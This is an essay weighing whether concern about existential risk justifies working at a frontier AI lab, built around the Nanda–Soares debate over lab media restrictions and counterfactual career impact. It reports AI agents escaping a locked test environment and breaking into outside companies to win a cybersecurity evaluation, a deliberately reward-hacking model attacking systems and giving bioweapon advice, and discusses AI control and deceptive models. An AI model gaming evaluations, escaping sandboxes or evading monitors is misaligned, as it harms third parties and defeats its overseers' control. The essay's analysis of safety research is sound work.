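# Whether Lowering Existential Risk Justifies Working at a Frontier AI Lab, and Whether Ordinary Corporate Conduct Changes the Answer

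## The question and the exchange it comes from

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. They employ a fair number of people who think this technology could kill everyone, and some of them took the job because they expect their work there to make a catastrophe less likely. Critics who share the fear often reply that such work mostly helps a dangerous race along or makes it look respectable. In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, argued about this in public with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race. Their disagreement came down to the seemingly minor question of whether a company's control over what its staff tell journalists should count against working there.

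Existential risk means the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. Existential worries about AI usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the superintelligence that might follow it. Nobody has shown a reliable way to ensure that a system much more capable than its makers would pursue what they intend. If such a system had the wrong aims, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, perhaps permanently.

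The heads of the labs say much of this themselves. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, then said that developers may have to pace their progress to give society time to harden. The break-in was a small but real case of AI agents pursuing a goal by means their developers had tried to rule out, though it was nowhere near an existential threat.

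Staff at the labs followed within about a week with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacks tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and listed recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, among the signatories' central concerns.

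Jobs at a lab differ in ways that matter to the argument. The main purpose of a safety role is to make AI systems or their deployment less dangerous, while that of a capabilities role is to make AI systems more powerful. Nanda has a safety role. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. People in that field try to work out what computations happen inside a model. In a hiring notice, Nanda wrote that the company's wider AGI Safety and Alignment Team aims to reduce existential risks from AI.

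The boundary is blurry in places. Training a model not to game its reward signal or flatter its users makes it both safer and a better product, and Nanda has pointed out that most people who do this work don't think much about AGI safety. A job title also doesn't settle what someone believes. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic, who joined the September 2025 discussion, gave a roughly 70 percent chance that a decades-long global moratorium would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The same researcher thought the job was probably good on net, because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but counted the resulting acceleration (powerful AI arriving sooner) as a downside.

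### The request for a public stance

That discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. It began with a post by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, addressed to people who joined a lab to reduce existential risk, who think the current race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban on building AGI. They used "ban" to mean a coordinated halt to whatever kind of AI the person expects to be lethal, at least until someone knows how to build it safely.

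They proposed a norm for each of three groups. Worried lab employees should say publicly that they oppose the current regime of AI development and favour a ban. People with influence inside a lab should press it to let staff say such things without official retaliation, and should tell the public if it refuses. Everyone else in the community that cares about existential risk should praise people who join a lab while speaking out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join and keep quiet.

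In the post, Bagiński and Buteau accepted that a person might stay at a lab, work hard and even want their own lab to win if some lab must, so long as they were open about preferring that every lab stop. They called coordination "plan A" and making the race marginally less bad "plan B", and their main argument was that plan A needs common knowledge. Researchers who privately want a halt must each know that the others want it too, and politicians must know it, before anyone can count on anyone else. Silence from the people closest to the technology prevents this. Their second reason concerned the employee's own character. They argued that a person inside a lab may give up a little independence at a time, each step reasonable when taken alone, and end up defending a job that no longer resembles the one they set out to do. Speaking publicly takes some personal sacrifice, so it gives outsiders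 a bit of evidence that the original motive was sincere.

They set a demanding standard for speaking out "publicly", which you fail if your colleagues can't tell whether you would prefer a ban to racing. One reader called the third norm a threat by proxy. An author answered that nobody owed silent employees maximum respect in the first place, and compared the norm to the dirty looks someone gets for taking all the pizza at a conference.

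### Nanda's refusal and Soares's reply

Nanda declined, first because he does not hold the belief the post assumes. He wrote that a ban might be nice in theory, but he considered it politically infeasible and likely to go badly if governments attempted it with realistic levels of competence. He also did not think alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) is so hard that every plan within the current approach to AI must fail. If he were to campaign publicly for a policy, he would pick one with better odds.

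His other reason would apply even to someone who agreed with the post. He thought a public statement from a lab researcher would probably go unnoticed and do nothing, and that if people inside the company did notice, they would resent the trouble and listen to him less. He later explained that senior figures might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, which would hurt any plan that depends on persuading those figures. He accepted that readers might find his position suspicious, but asked them, before concluding that the job had corrupted him, to consider that he might simply disagree.

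Nanda did agree with a milder statement from Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI. Gao had written in the same discussion that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished the world could coordinate not to. Nanda thought this was much weaker than what the post called for, since a person can wish for coordination in principle and still think that no actual treaty would work.

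Soares answered that the value of speaking doesn't depend on whether a ban is feasible. He said policymakers are unsure whether the race and the danger are real, partly because people at the labs so rarely say the world would be better off without the race. A lab employee who says there is a lot of risk can sound like someone asking for more funding, he argued, but it is hard to mistake "please shut everyone down, including us, I'm only here because others are allowed to do it" for such a request.

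Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had already said the same thing and the chief executives had not. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to say it. Soares thought that if even twelve respected people inside one lab did, their colleagues could voice a wider range of opinions without seeming extreme.

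Ten months later, the open letter was an imperfect test of this. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), reproduced a count by Andrew Trask of 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4 percent of their combined staff on LinkedIn's figures. The share ranged from 9.8 percent at Anthropic to 1.9 percent at Google, and Nanda was among those who signed. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is much less than asking everyone to stop, so Nanda's guess about the stronger statement still stands. The number of lab employees willing to sign something similar has clearly grown.

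Nanda and Soares nearly agreed about persuasion inside the company. Nanda liked the idea of internal memos and blunt comments in company-wide channels, and Soares conceded that this was probably better than going public for a researcher without a public profile. They disagreed more about podcasts and interviews, where Soares said listeners hear cheerful technical optimism from alignment researchers and come away thinking that the scientists have things under control.

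Nanda granted the point and explained why he thought it hard to avoid. He guessed that large companies generally let employees talk to the media as long as they don't cause damaging headlines, and that those who do stop getting permission. His own practice was to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that someone who took his 80,000 Hours interview for his full opinion might draw some wrong conclusions, and called this a real drawback that he thought worth accepting.

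Soares replied that if keeping both the job and the podcasts required silence on this point, then leaving and saying why began to look much better. The rest of this report examines the argument in Nanda's answer. He wrote that someone very worried about existential risk should join an AGI lab only if they think that, all things considered, doing so will reduce that risk, and that "discovering that the company does a normal company thing shouldn't change that."

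### Where each of them draws the line

Nanda could imagine an employee being fired for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to express inflammatory views that bring the employer bad publicity, but he didn't defend firing people for their opinions alone. He thought a company could reasonably object to the podcast appearances because the employee would in effect be running an advocacy campaign on the side, though even then he wasn't confident that it would fire anyone. For a single remark, or one on an obscure blog, he expected a warning or nothing at all.

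Soares had a smaller act in mind: a researcher mentions in passing, in a friendly tone, that of course the whole situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better, and then gets on with the technical conversation. He compared this to Cato the Elder, the Roman senator who ended speeches on any subject by adding that Carthage must be destroyed. If a company would fire or sideline someone for that, Soares said, contributing to that company is substantially worse than the person's next best opportunity. He agreed that a company could fairly be annoyed by staff who went on podcasts to denounce the industry for two hours at a time.

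Nanda then separated two penalties. The passing remark would probably lead the company to bar the researcher from media work, perhaps after first advising them not to repeat it. Dismissal would become a possibility only if the researcher kept giving interviews after the company had said no, and the offence would then be disobeying an instruction rather than holding a belief.

Soares wrote that even withdrawing permission over such a remark would be "really sketchy" behaviour by a company, and that working there would probably be substantially worse than the alternative, partly because the researcher would be alignmentwashing, his term for making a dangerous project look responsible. A first warning bothered him much less, because he thought Google might well issue one out of bureaucratic habit. He urged researchers who got one to push back and see what the company decided. Nanda, who sees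 large companies as loose collections of departments, thought that even a bad media policy would be little evidence about the rest of the organisation.

So they agree about most of the cases. Neither defends firing someone for a friendly aside, and neither thinks a company must tolerate a sustained campaign by its own employee. They disagree about a company that lets the researcher keep the job, salary and research but no longer allows them to speak publicly.

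### The argument in numbered steps

Nanda was writing forum comments and never set his reasoning out formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person very worried about existential risk should join a frontier lab only if, all things considered, they think that joining lowers that risk. (Call this the risk test.)
2. Controlling what staff say in public is normal for large companies.
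3. Normal conduct of this kind is not notable evidence that a company makes unsafe decisions.
4. Media work is a small part of the employee's effect on the risk.

Therefore, discovering that a lab controls what its staff say in public should not change the decision to work there.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Under the risk test, a discovery about the company matters if it changes the employee's estimate of how much good the job does. Discovering that the company restricts what its staff say could change that estimate in two ways. First, the restriction could reveal something about the company, for instance that its managers won't listen to warnings. According to premise 3, it doesn't reveal much. Premise 2 is meant to support this, because if careful and careless companies both restrict their staff, the restriction doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Second, the restriction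 could do harm directly by keeping true and important statements from the public. Premise 4 is meant to show that this harm is small.

Soares did not dispute the risk test, and he made the same sort of comparison as Nanda when he called a job "worse than the next best opportunity". He challenged premise 3 because he was especially sceptical that a company would let staff achieve much in private if it won't let them acknowledge in public what leading experts already say. He also challenged premise 4, holding that alignment researchers' apparent approval helps to keep the race going. If he is right, a researcher's public silence could matter far more than the few hours a year that interviews take up.

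Premise 4 is also based partly on Nanda's own job, where he counted his research and his influence on colleagues as nearly all of his impact. He added that only a small fraction of lab safety staff do any media work. The premise may therefore hold for most of them, but it would fail for someone whose main contribution is explaining the danger to the public. A small drawback is also negligible only next to a large benefit, so a minor discovery could change the decision of someone who thought the job barely worth taking.

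The argument also has a logical gap, because "only if" states a necessary condition, which may not be sufficient. A surgeon should operate only if the operation is likely to help the patient, but the patient also has to consent. Similarly, the risk test rules out joining for anyone who thinks that joining would raise the risk or leave it unchanged, but it doesn't establish that anyone who expects to lower the risk may join. Someone could accept all four premises and keep the same estimate of the good they would do, yet turn down the job on learning of the media rules because they think it wrong to help mislead the public. To reach Nanda's conclusion, the argument needs the further premise that ordinary corporate conduct could not breach any other condition on taking the job.

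## What the risk test requires

The risk test fits in a sentence, but people who apply it can have quite different comparisons in mind. Someone with an offer from a lab could ask any of these questions:

1. Is the company good for the world?
2. Is the world safer with this person in the post than with whoever the company would hire instead?
3. Is it safer than if this person took the best job open to them elsewhere?
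4. Does the person merely believe that joining lowers the risk, or is it true?

A researcher might do more good at a reckless company than the next candidate would, but less than the same researcher would have done at a university.

### Whether the company has to be good

Many critics of lab work argue that nobody who fears the AI race should work for one of the firms driving it. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed how this argument applied to him in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where he wrote about how advanced AI might go wrong, and he was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing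 this or playing an important part in it.

Carlsmith's first-pass view was that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, meaning averaged over possible outcomes weighted by probability. He felt worse about today's AI industry when he pictured it without Anthropic. He was less sure of this view than he wanted to be, and he warned that anyone imagining Anthropic's absence must also imagine what all of its staff would be doing instead. But he called whether the company is net good "not, for me, a decisive crux" in deciding whether to work there, provided that his own work would be net good. He knew safety-focused people at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there.

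This seems logically correct. A company's effect combines the effects of thousands of people, and someone who takes a job there controls only their own. The company's overall effect is still a reasonable first guess at the effect of one job, though. Carlsmith himself wrote that a new employee should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who thinks a lab is harmful therefore needs a specific reason to believe that their own job would have the opposite effect.

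80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) concludes that "it's complicated". The organisation thinks a lab job is the best option for some of its readers, but that some lab jobs might be extremely harmful. It favours technical safety research, some governance work, designing rules for releasing new systems, and information security. It thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall, because the work deals directly with the main sources of danger.

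Most other jobs at a lab, from scaling up models to marketing and HR, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about them. It guesses that securing powerful systems against theft helps however irresponsible the company is, but that working in its communications department very much doesn't. So the company's character matters much more for a communications job than for a security job.

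### Subtracting the next hire

Someone can do visible good and still leave things worse than they would have been. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient revives but has permanent spinal damage, whereas the paramedics would have achieved a full recovery. To find the bystander's counterfactual effect, you have to subtract what the paramedics would have done. The same subtraction works for a job:

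> effect of joining = (own effect in the post) − (next hire's effect in the post)

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) explained this in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* with an imaginary doctor, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie's work is therefore highly replaceable, and by taking the job she saves only one extra life a week.

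MacAskill applied the idea to controversial employers as well. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Another engineer would have taken the job, so her choice makes the climate worse only if she causes more carbon dioxide emissions than that person would have. She can also give away a large part of her salary. His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill concluded that working for an immoral organisation isn't automatically immoral.

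However, Schindler is an odd model for a safety researcher. He helped partly by doing his job badly, but a safety researcher has to do the job well, and good safety work can also make the company's product more attractive.

The person's own alternatives come in next. If the candidate joins the lab, the outside organisation hires someone else. If the candidate goes outside, the lab hires someone else. To compare the two choices, subtract one whole situation from the other:

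> (candidate at lab + other hire outside) − (next hire at lab + candidate outside)
>
> = (candidate at lab − next hire at lab) − (candidate outside − other hire outside)

The second line is the effect of joining the lab minus the effect of joining the outside organisation. Both effects should therefore exclude what the next hire would have achieved in the same job. It would be a mistake to compare the small difference someone makes at a lab with everything they would visibly achieve at a nonprofit, where somebody else might also have done most of the work.

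Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty about joining Anthropic concerned the alternatives, and that if he ever left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere. One reader replied that he had overlooked an obvious alternative, which was to work against the labs, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith had discussed and supported efforts to restrain AI development, but he thought the world also needed progress on making AI safe, and that people inside labs could help with restraint too, for example by getting their company to share credible evidence of danger. The reader was right that the alternatives should include jobs aimed at stopping the labs. 80,000 Hours also lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, think tanks and university groups, and notes that there are far more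 such jobs than there used to be.

A person's "own effect" should include what the job leads to. 80,000 Hours thinks that for people early in their careers, the skills, contacts and credentials they gain can matter more than the work itself. It is wary of using these later benefits to justify harmful work now, though it does not rule this out.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One unit is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, one unit saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now. A lab has offered a candidate a safety role and has another person in mind if the candidate says no.

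| | Candidate | Next hire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Influence on the lab's decisions | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Acceleration | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Endorsement of the company | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The endorsement row is the harm from what Soares calls alignmentwashing. Joining is worth +1, which is more than zero, so it passes the risk test. Suppose the candidate also has an outside offer, and has already subtracted the good the next hire would do there. The candidate would do more good by taking the offer if it is post A, worth +1.5, but by joining the lab if it is post B, worth +0.7.

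The candidate's research is the largest item in the first column, but it doesn't change the result because the next hire would do it equally well. The same is true of the harms, which the next hire would also cause. The result therefore depends on what the next hire would do, and 80,000 Hours now thinks people rarely know that.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology. In its early days, the organisation sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero, and used this to partly defend taking potentially harmful work. It later worried that the argument had put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. The post gives three reasons to doubt the simple version of the argument, each of which can change the result in the example.

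One is that the employer might not find anybody else at the same salary. If the lab would leave the post empty, there is no next hire to subtract, and joining is worth the full +4. If the post would stay empty with probability *p*, joining is worth 1 + 3*p*, which beats post A when *p* is above one in six. A chance that high seems plausible, since 80,000 Hours reports that labs can find safety roles very hard to fill.

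The top candidate is also likely to be better than the runner-up, perhaps much better. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, said it "wouldn't be crazy" for the best applicant to have twice the impact of the marginal one, even when hundreds of people apply. If a few people are far more productive than everyone else, the two best applicants can still differ widely. With that ratio, the next hire in the example would contribute +2 instead of +3, and joining would be worth +2, more than either outside post.

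Todd was giving his impression of hiring at organisations that work on the problems 80,000 Hours cares about, and he had no measurements from frontier labs. 80,000 Hours also points out that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person. If the work is harmful, that gap means you would do more harm than they would.

Finally, the estimate needs a correction for what the displaced candidate does instead. If the person who misses out on the lab job goes to a safety nonprofit and contributes +0.6 there, the value of joining rises to +1.6, just ahead of post A. If they join a capabilities team and contribute −0.6, it falls to +0.4, behind post B. (This assumes that the figures for A and B already allow for whoever those posts would displace.) The displaced candidate may push out a third person, and so on, until someone takes a job that would have stayed empty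 or leaves the field. Nobody can trace that whole chain. Most people who apply for safety roles presumably care about safety, so the correction is probably positive for such roles, but that is a guess.

80,000 Hours concluded that people should either research their particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do without them, or rely on sturdier considerations, such as whether the job suits them and whether the organisation does valuable work. That is sensible advice for choosing a career in general, but the risk test still requires the subtraction because it is about the difference one person makes. The three reasons show that when the estimate is +1, the true value could easily be +0.4 or +2, so a candidate shouldn't accept or turn down post A because of a difference of half a unit.

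On the example's numbers, Nanda is right that ordinary corporate conduct shouldn't change the decision. Suppose the candidate learns that the lab doesn't let its researchers criticise the AI race in interviews, and concludes that the harm from endorsement is −1 instead of −0.5. The next hire would work under the same rule, so both totals fall by half a unit and joining is still worth +1.

But suppose the candidate also takes the rule as a sign that the lab's managers listen less than expected, and so halves both figures for influence, to +1 and +0.5. Joining is now worth +0.5, so it still passes the risk test, but post B has become the better job. A discovery about the company can therefore change what the candidate ought to do without changing the result of the test, at least if the lab was only slightly ahead before. Whether a media rule is such a sign is an empirical question.

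### Belief, truth and averages

Nanda's wording makes the test depend on what the person thinks. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can act on facts they don't have. But someone could sincerely believe that their work lowers the risk, be badly wrong, and spend ten years raising it. They would pass the test as worded, even though the true effect of their work means they should never have joined.

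A standard between these two seems more useful. It would require a belief that the evidence supports after an honest attempt to find out, much as people judge a doctor by whether a prescription was reasonable given the symptoms. It excuses bad luck but not wishful thinking, which may be a serious problem for people whose salary depends on the answer.

A belief can be reasonable without being confident. One researcher who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote that the job reduces existential risk on net, but also gave about a 25 percent chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. These views are consistent, but "probably helpful" isn't enough to pass the test, because how bad the mistake would be matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose a job has a 75 percent chance of being worth +4 and a 25 percent chance of being worth −8. On average it is worth 3 − 2 = +1, so it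 passes. If the bad case is −16 instead, the average is 3 − 4 = −1, and the person should not take the job, even though it would most likely do good.

### Whether the condition is too strict or too lax

Nobody thinks primary school teachers should resign because their work doesn't lower the risk of human extinction, so it may seem unfair to demand more from a lab employee. This objection is part of an old philosophical dispute about whether people may put their own plans and commitments ahead of the demands of morality. Benjamin Lange takes up the question in *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?* (2016). He observes that almost everyone assumes they have this freedom when choosing a career, though a career lasts around 80,000 hours and could do a great deal of good.

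Nanda's condition doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved, because it restricts only the decision to join a lab and leaves people free to teach, bake or play the cello. The restriction makes sense for someone who believes that the labs are the source of existential risk and that an extra employee normally increases the risk, whereas a teacher normally has almost no effect on it.

The wording does seem too strict in marginal cases. A cook in a lab's canteen, whom the company could replace in a week, makes no difference to the risk. "Only if joining lowers the risk" rules the cook out, which is harsh. A condition that joining must not raise the risk would allow the cook to join but still exclude anyone who expects to do damage. The stricter version does leave a margin for error, because an engineer who calculates that their effect on a racing company is roughly zero has probably overlooked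 some harm. That is a good reason to hold engineers to the stricter version, but it has little relevance to cooks.

The answer also depends on what "should" means. MacAskill ranks careers by altruistic reason, or what someone should do insofar as they want to be altruistic. He distinguishes this from obligation, and says that an action requiring too great a personal sacrifice plausibly couldn't be obligatory. Nanda's condition is easiest to defend in this sense, as advice to people who want to reduce the risk, because a job that doesn't reduce it doesn't serve their purpose. The claim that they would also be wrong to take such a job is stronger, and needs an argument about harm and responsibility.

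The opposite complaint, that the condition is too lax, is stronger. Someone who takes a lab job worth +1 when they could do +10 at a government institute passes the test but gives up nine tenths of the good they could have done. Nanda never claimed that passing was enough, but people may well stop looking for better options once a job passes, especially when the lab pays several times as much.

Soares's comparison with the next best opportunity reveals this mistake, and it is the better test for anyone who wants to lower the risk as much as they can. But a duty to choose the best opportunity would demand too much. A researcher does nothing wrong by choosing a post worth +1.4 near their family over one worth +1.5 abroad.

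### Whom the condition binds

Nanda addressed the condition to people who are "very worried" about existential risk, but didn't say how worried someone must be to count. Carlsmith, who gives a double-digit probability of disaster, clearly counts. The condition doesn't apply to an engineer who regards talk of extinction as science fiction, so it gives that engineer no reason to turn down a job at OpenAI.

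The condition is best understood as a check on whether people's careers fit what they already believe, so it can't do much about people who don't think the danger is real. To persuade the engineer, you would first have to argue about the risk itself. This can look like a reward for not thinking about the danger. But someone who suspects the danger is real and avoids reading about it to stay comfortable in the job is in a worse position than the engineer, because their work affects the world in the same way whatever they let themselves believe.

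People who already work at a lab and worry about existential risk can use the same subtraction to decide whether to stay, though some of the terms change. A replacement would need time to learn the job, which makes an experienced researcher harder to replace than a new one. Resigning can also have effects that declining an offer doesn't, because journalists may report why a senior researcher left but rarely cover candidates who decline offers.

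The condition applies to one person at a time, which can mislead people who all reason alike. Suppose ten equally capable and worried researchers apply for one safety role. Each sees that the other nine could do the work just as well and concludes that joining would be worth nothing. If all ten withdraw, the lab hires someone who doesn't care about the danger. Carlsmith mentions approaches to decision-making that try to avoid this by having each person consider that others in a similar position will probably choose as they do. The same reasoning applies to harmful work. Ten engineers can each be right that a capabilities project would go ahead without them, even though it goes ahead because of their combined work.

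## What one employee can change, for better and for worse

In the worked example, the candidate's scores were +4 for safety research, +2 for influence and −1.5 for acceleration, all invented. To estimate them properly, the candidate would need to know how an ordinary week's work at a lab changes the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. But several people who work at the labs have described the steps between their work and its effect on that chance, which makes it easier to see where the good they hope to do could fail to happen.

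### Research on unreleased models

A lab's safety researchers can experiment on models that outsiders can't use yet. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, adds that their findings reach the people who could act on them more directly. An outside researcher has to hope that somebody at the lab reads the paper, believes it and changes what they are doing, while inside the lab it is part of some manager's job to argue for the findings.

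*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives a good example. Labs train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Some environments have flaws that let a model score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own flawed environments. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and it would give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

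An outsider could not have run this experiment, because the environments belong to Anthropic. But it lowers existential risk only if someone cleans up the real environments as a result, the lesson holds for far more capable models, and cheating in training could have led to a catastrophe. Anthropic does not think cheating explains all of its alignment problems.

A lot of useful research needs no special access. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and manages Nanda, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the outside work most useful to DeepMind was probably the research on AI control by Redwood Research, a small nonprofit. Control means keeping a system from doing damage even if it has bad aims, for instance by having a trusted weaker model check the work of an untrusted stronger one. Shah expects DeepMind to rely on arguments based on control, in the medium term,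 to show that its Gemini models are safe to use inside the company. Redwood developed much of the thinking, which DeepMind's employees now have to put into practice.

### Getting a known measure into the product

Shah's team is short of people for that last step. He said they have plenty of ideas and know what to do. But Gemini is a single set of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking many languages and running fast. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so DeepMind can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix everything. The team therefore increasingly prefers people who will "do the obvious thing and land it" to people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper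 about it.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when the people responsible for a model decide whether to adopt a technique, they consider whether it solves a real problem, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, how much it costs to run and how hard it is to build. A monitor that catches users planning cybercrime, for example, must almost never flag innocent requests, and he said academic papers often don't check this.

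The difficulty of implementing a safety technique can outweigh everything else. Anthropic once made a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, by amplifying a single concept inside the model. Nanda imagined doing the same to Gemini with the concept "be ethical". This would need hardly any extra computation, but an engineer would have to change finely tuned code that many other teams rely on, and those teams would resist. A separate program that only reads the model's output would be easier to get adopted. Nanda also looks for colleagues who want the same technique for their own reasons. Once a company monitors its models for a commercial purpose, adding a check that matters for AGI is a much smaller request, especially if the safety team has already written the code.

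Nanda now considers it "incredibly wrong" to think that a company will adopt any useful measure sooner or later, whoever works there. He used to think something like this, by analogy with the stock market, where other traders have usually taken any easy profit already. But nobody at a large company has the sole job of looking for missed opportunities to make things safer, and people in machine learning tend to prefer problems they can already see. Some measures that nobody opposes will therefore take a very long time, or never happen, unless a safety team pushes for them. For those measures, an employee's counterfactual effect could be nearly as large as their visible one.

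But if DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, an engineer who gets one adopted may displace another, and the real gain is the difference between them. The measure may also be a mistake. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people were keen to add more alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with such research. The prevailing opinion has since reversed, and the field would now want to undo the work of an engineer who had got this text added, because it might teach a model how a malicious AI behaves and how to evade the safeguards against one.

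### Advising the people who decide

Nanda thinks an employee can have a lot of influence by becoming a technical adviser whom senior managers trust, and he named Shah as an example. The role takes considerable time away from research. The adviser also has to be willing to call some warnings scaremongering, so that managers listen when a warning is serious. The adviser lowers the risk only if managers ask for the advice, the advice is right, and they follow it even when it costs money.

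Wiblin asked Nanda about doubts raised by Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Barnes thought that many technical people join labs hoping to sway big decisions, but that this takes a specialised skill and they spend most of their time on research. Nanda partly agreed. He said the vast majority of people who affect safety at DeepMind do so by supporting a few senior colleagues, for instance with evidence that a technique works or with ready-to-use code. Their influence therefore depends on those colleagues keeping their jobs and the company's trust.

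In spring 2024 many safety-focused employees, including some very senior ones, left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. The same post says Sam Altman is still chief executive because employees backed him when the board removed him in 2023. Staff can clearly be powerful when most of them agree, but a worried minority can't count on getting its way.

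### Being there in a crisis

In the essay "Ten people on the inside", Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, considers a company that cares little about the danger. He argues in broad terms that a handful of worried employees could still put in place some safeguards that take few resources. This case for lab jobs should appeal to people who distrust the labs, because it doesn't require good managers, but it only works if those few employees are in the right place at the right time with safeguards ready to use.

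Nanda also stresses preparation. When a problem holds up a product launch, engineers use the quickest fix, which is usually to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. He thinks this often works but would fail against a model that deceives people. Under a safety framework, a company names a level of dangerous ability in advance and says it will have safeguards ready by the time a model reaches it. Nanda likes these frameworks because they create what he calls "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered DeepMind's early warning for cyberattack skills, people at the company worked hard on safeguards before the danger was real.

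OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when an AI agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. So a few people on call can, at least in principle, interrupt a frontier training run.

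The value of being at the lab during a crisis is very hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis in which staff could matter, a 10 percent chance that a particular employee is in the right position, and a 5 percent chance that this employee then makes the decisive difference. Multiplying these gives one chance in a thousand. If the decisive difference lowers existential risk by one percentage point, the job gains 10 units on the worked example's scale, which is more than the candidate's whole total. But these are all guesses, and overestimating any one of them tenfold would turn a gain of 1 unit into 10.

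### Strengthening a careful company

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that a frontier company can reduce risk in ways nobody else can. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility too, and it can tell the world how the most powerful models behave. If he is right, even an employee whose job has nothing to do with safety might lower the risk by helping such a company succeed. Karnofsky noted that he is "not exactly a neutral party", since he is married to Anthropic's president.

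He compared this to work for farm animals. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because it was cheap and they disliked the bad publicity. He guessed that companies had kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more, but he still thought this was the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had run. He also thinks AI risk can't become low without government policy, so the company can only improve a bad situation.

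The history of the labs' safety policies gives his argument mixed support. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic did this in February 2026, five months before the break-ins, and its rivals could copy that decision too.

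### How much one person speeds things up

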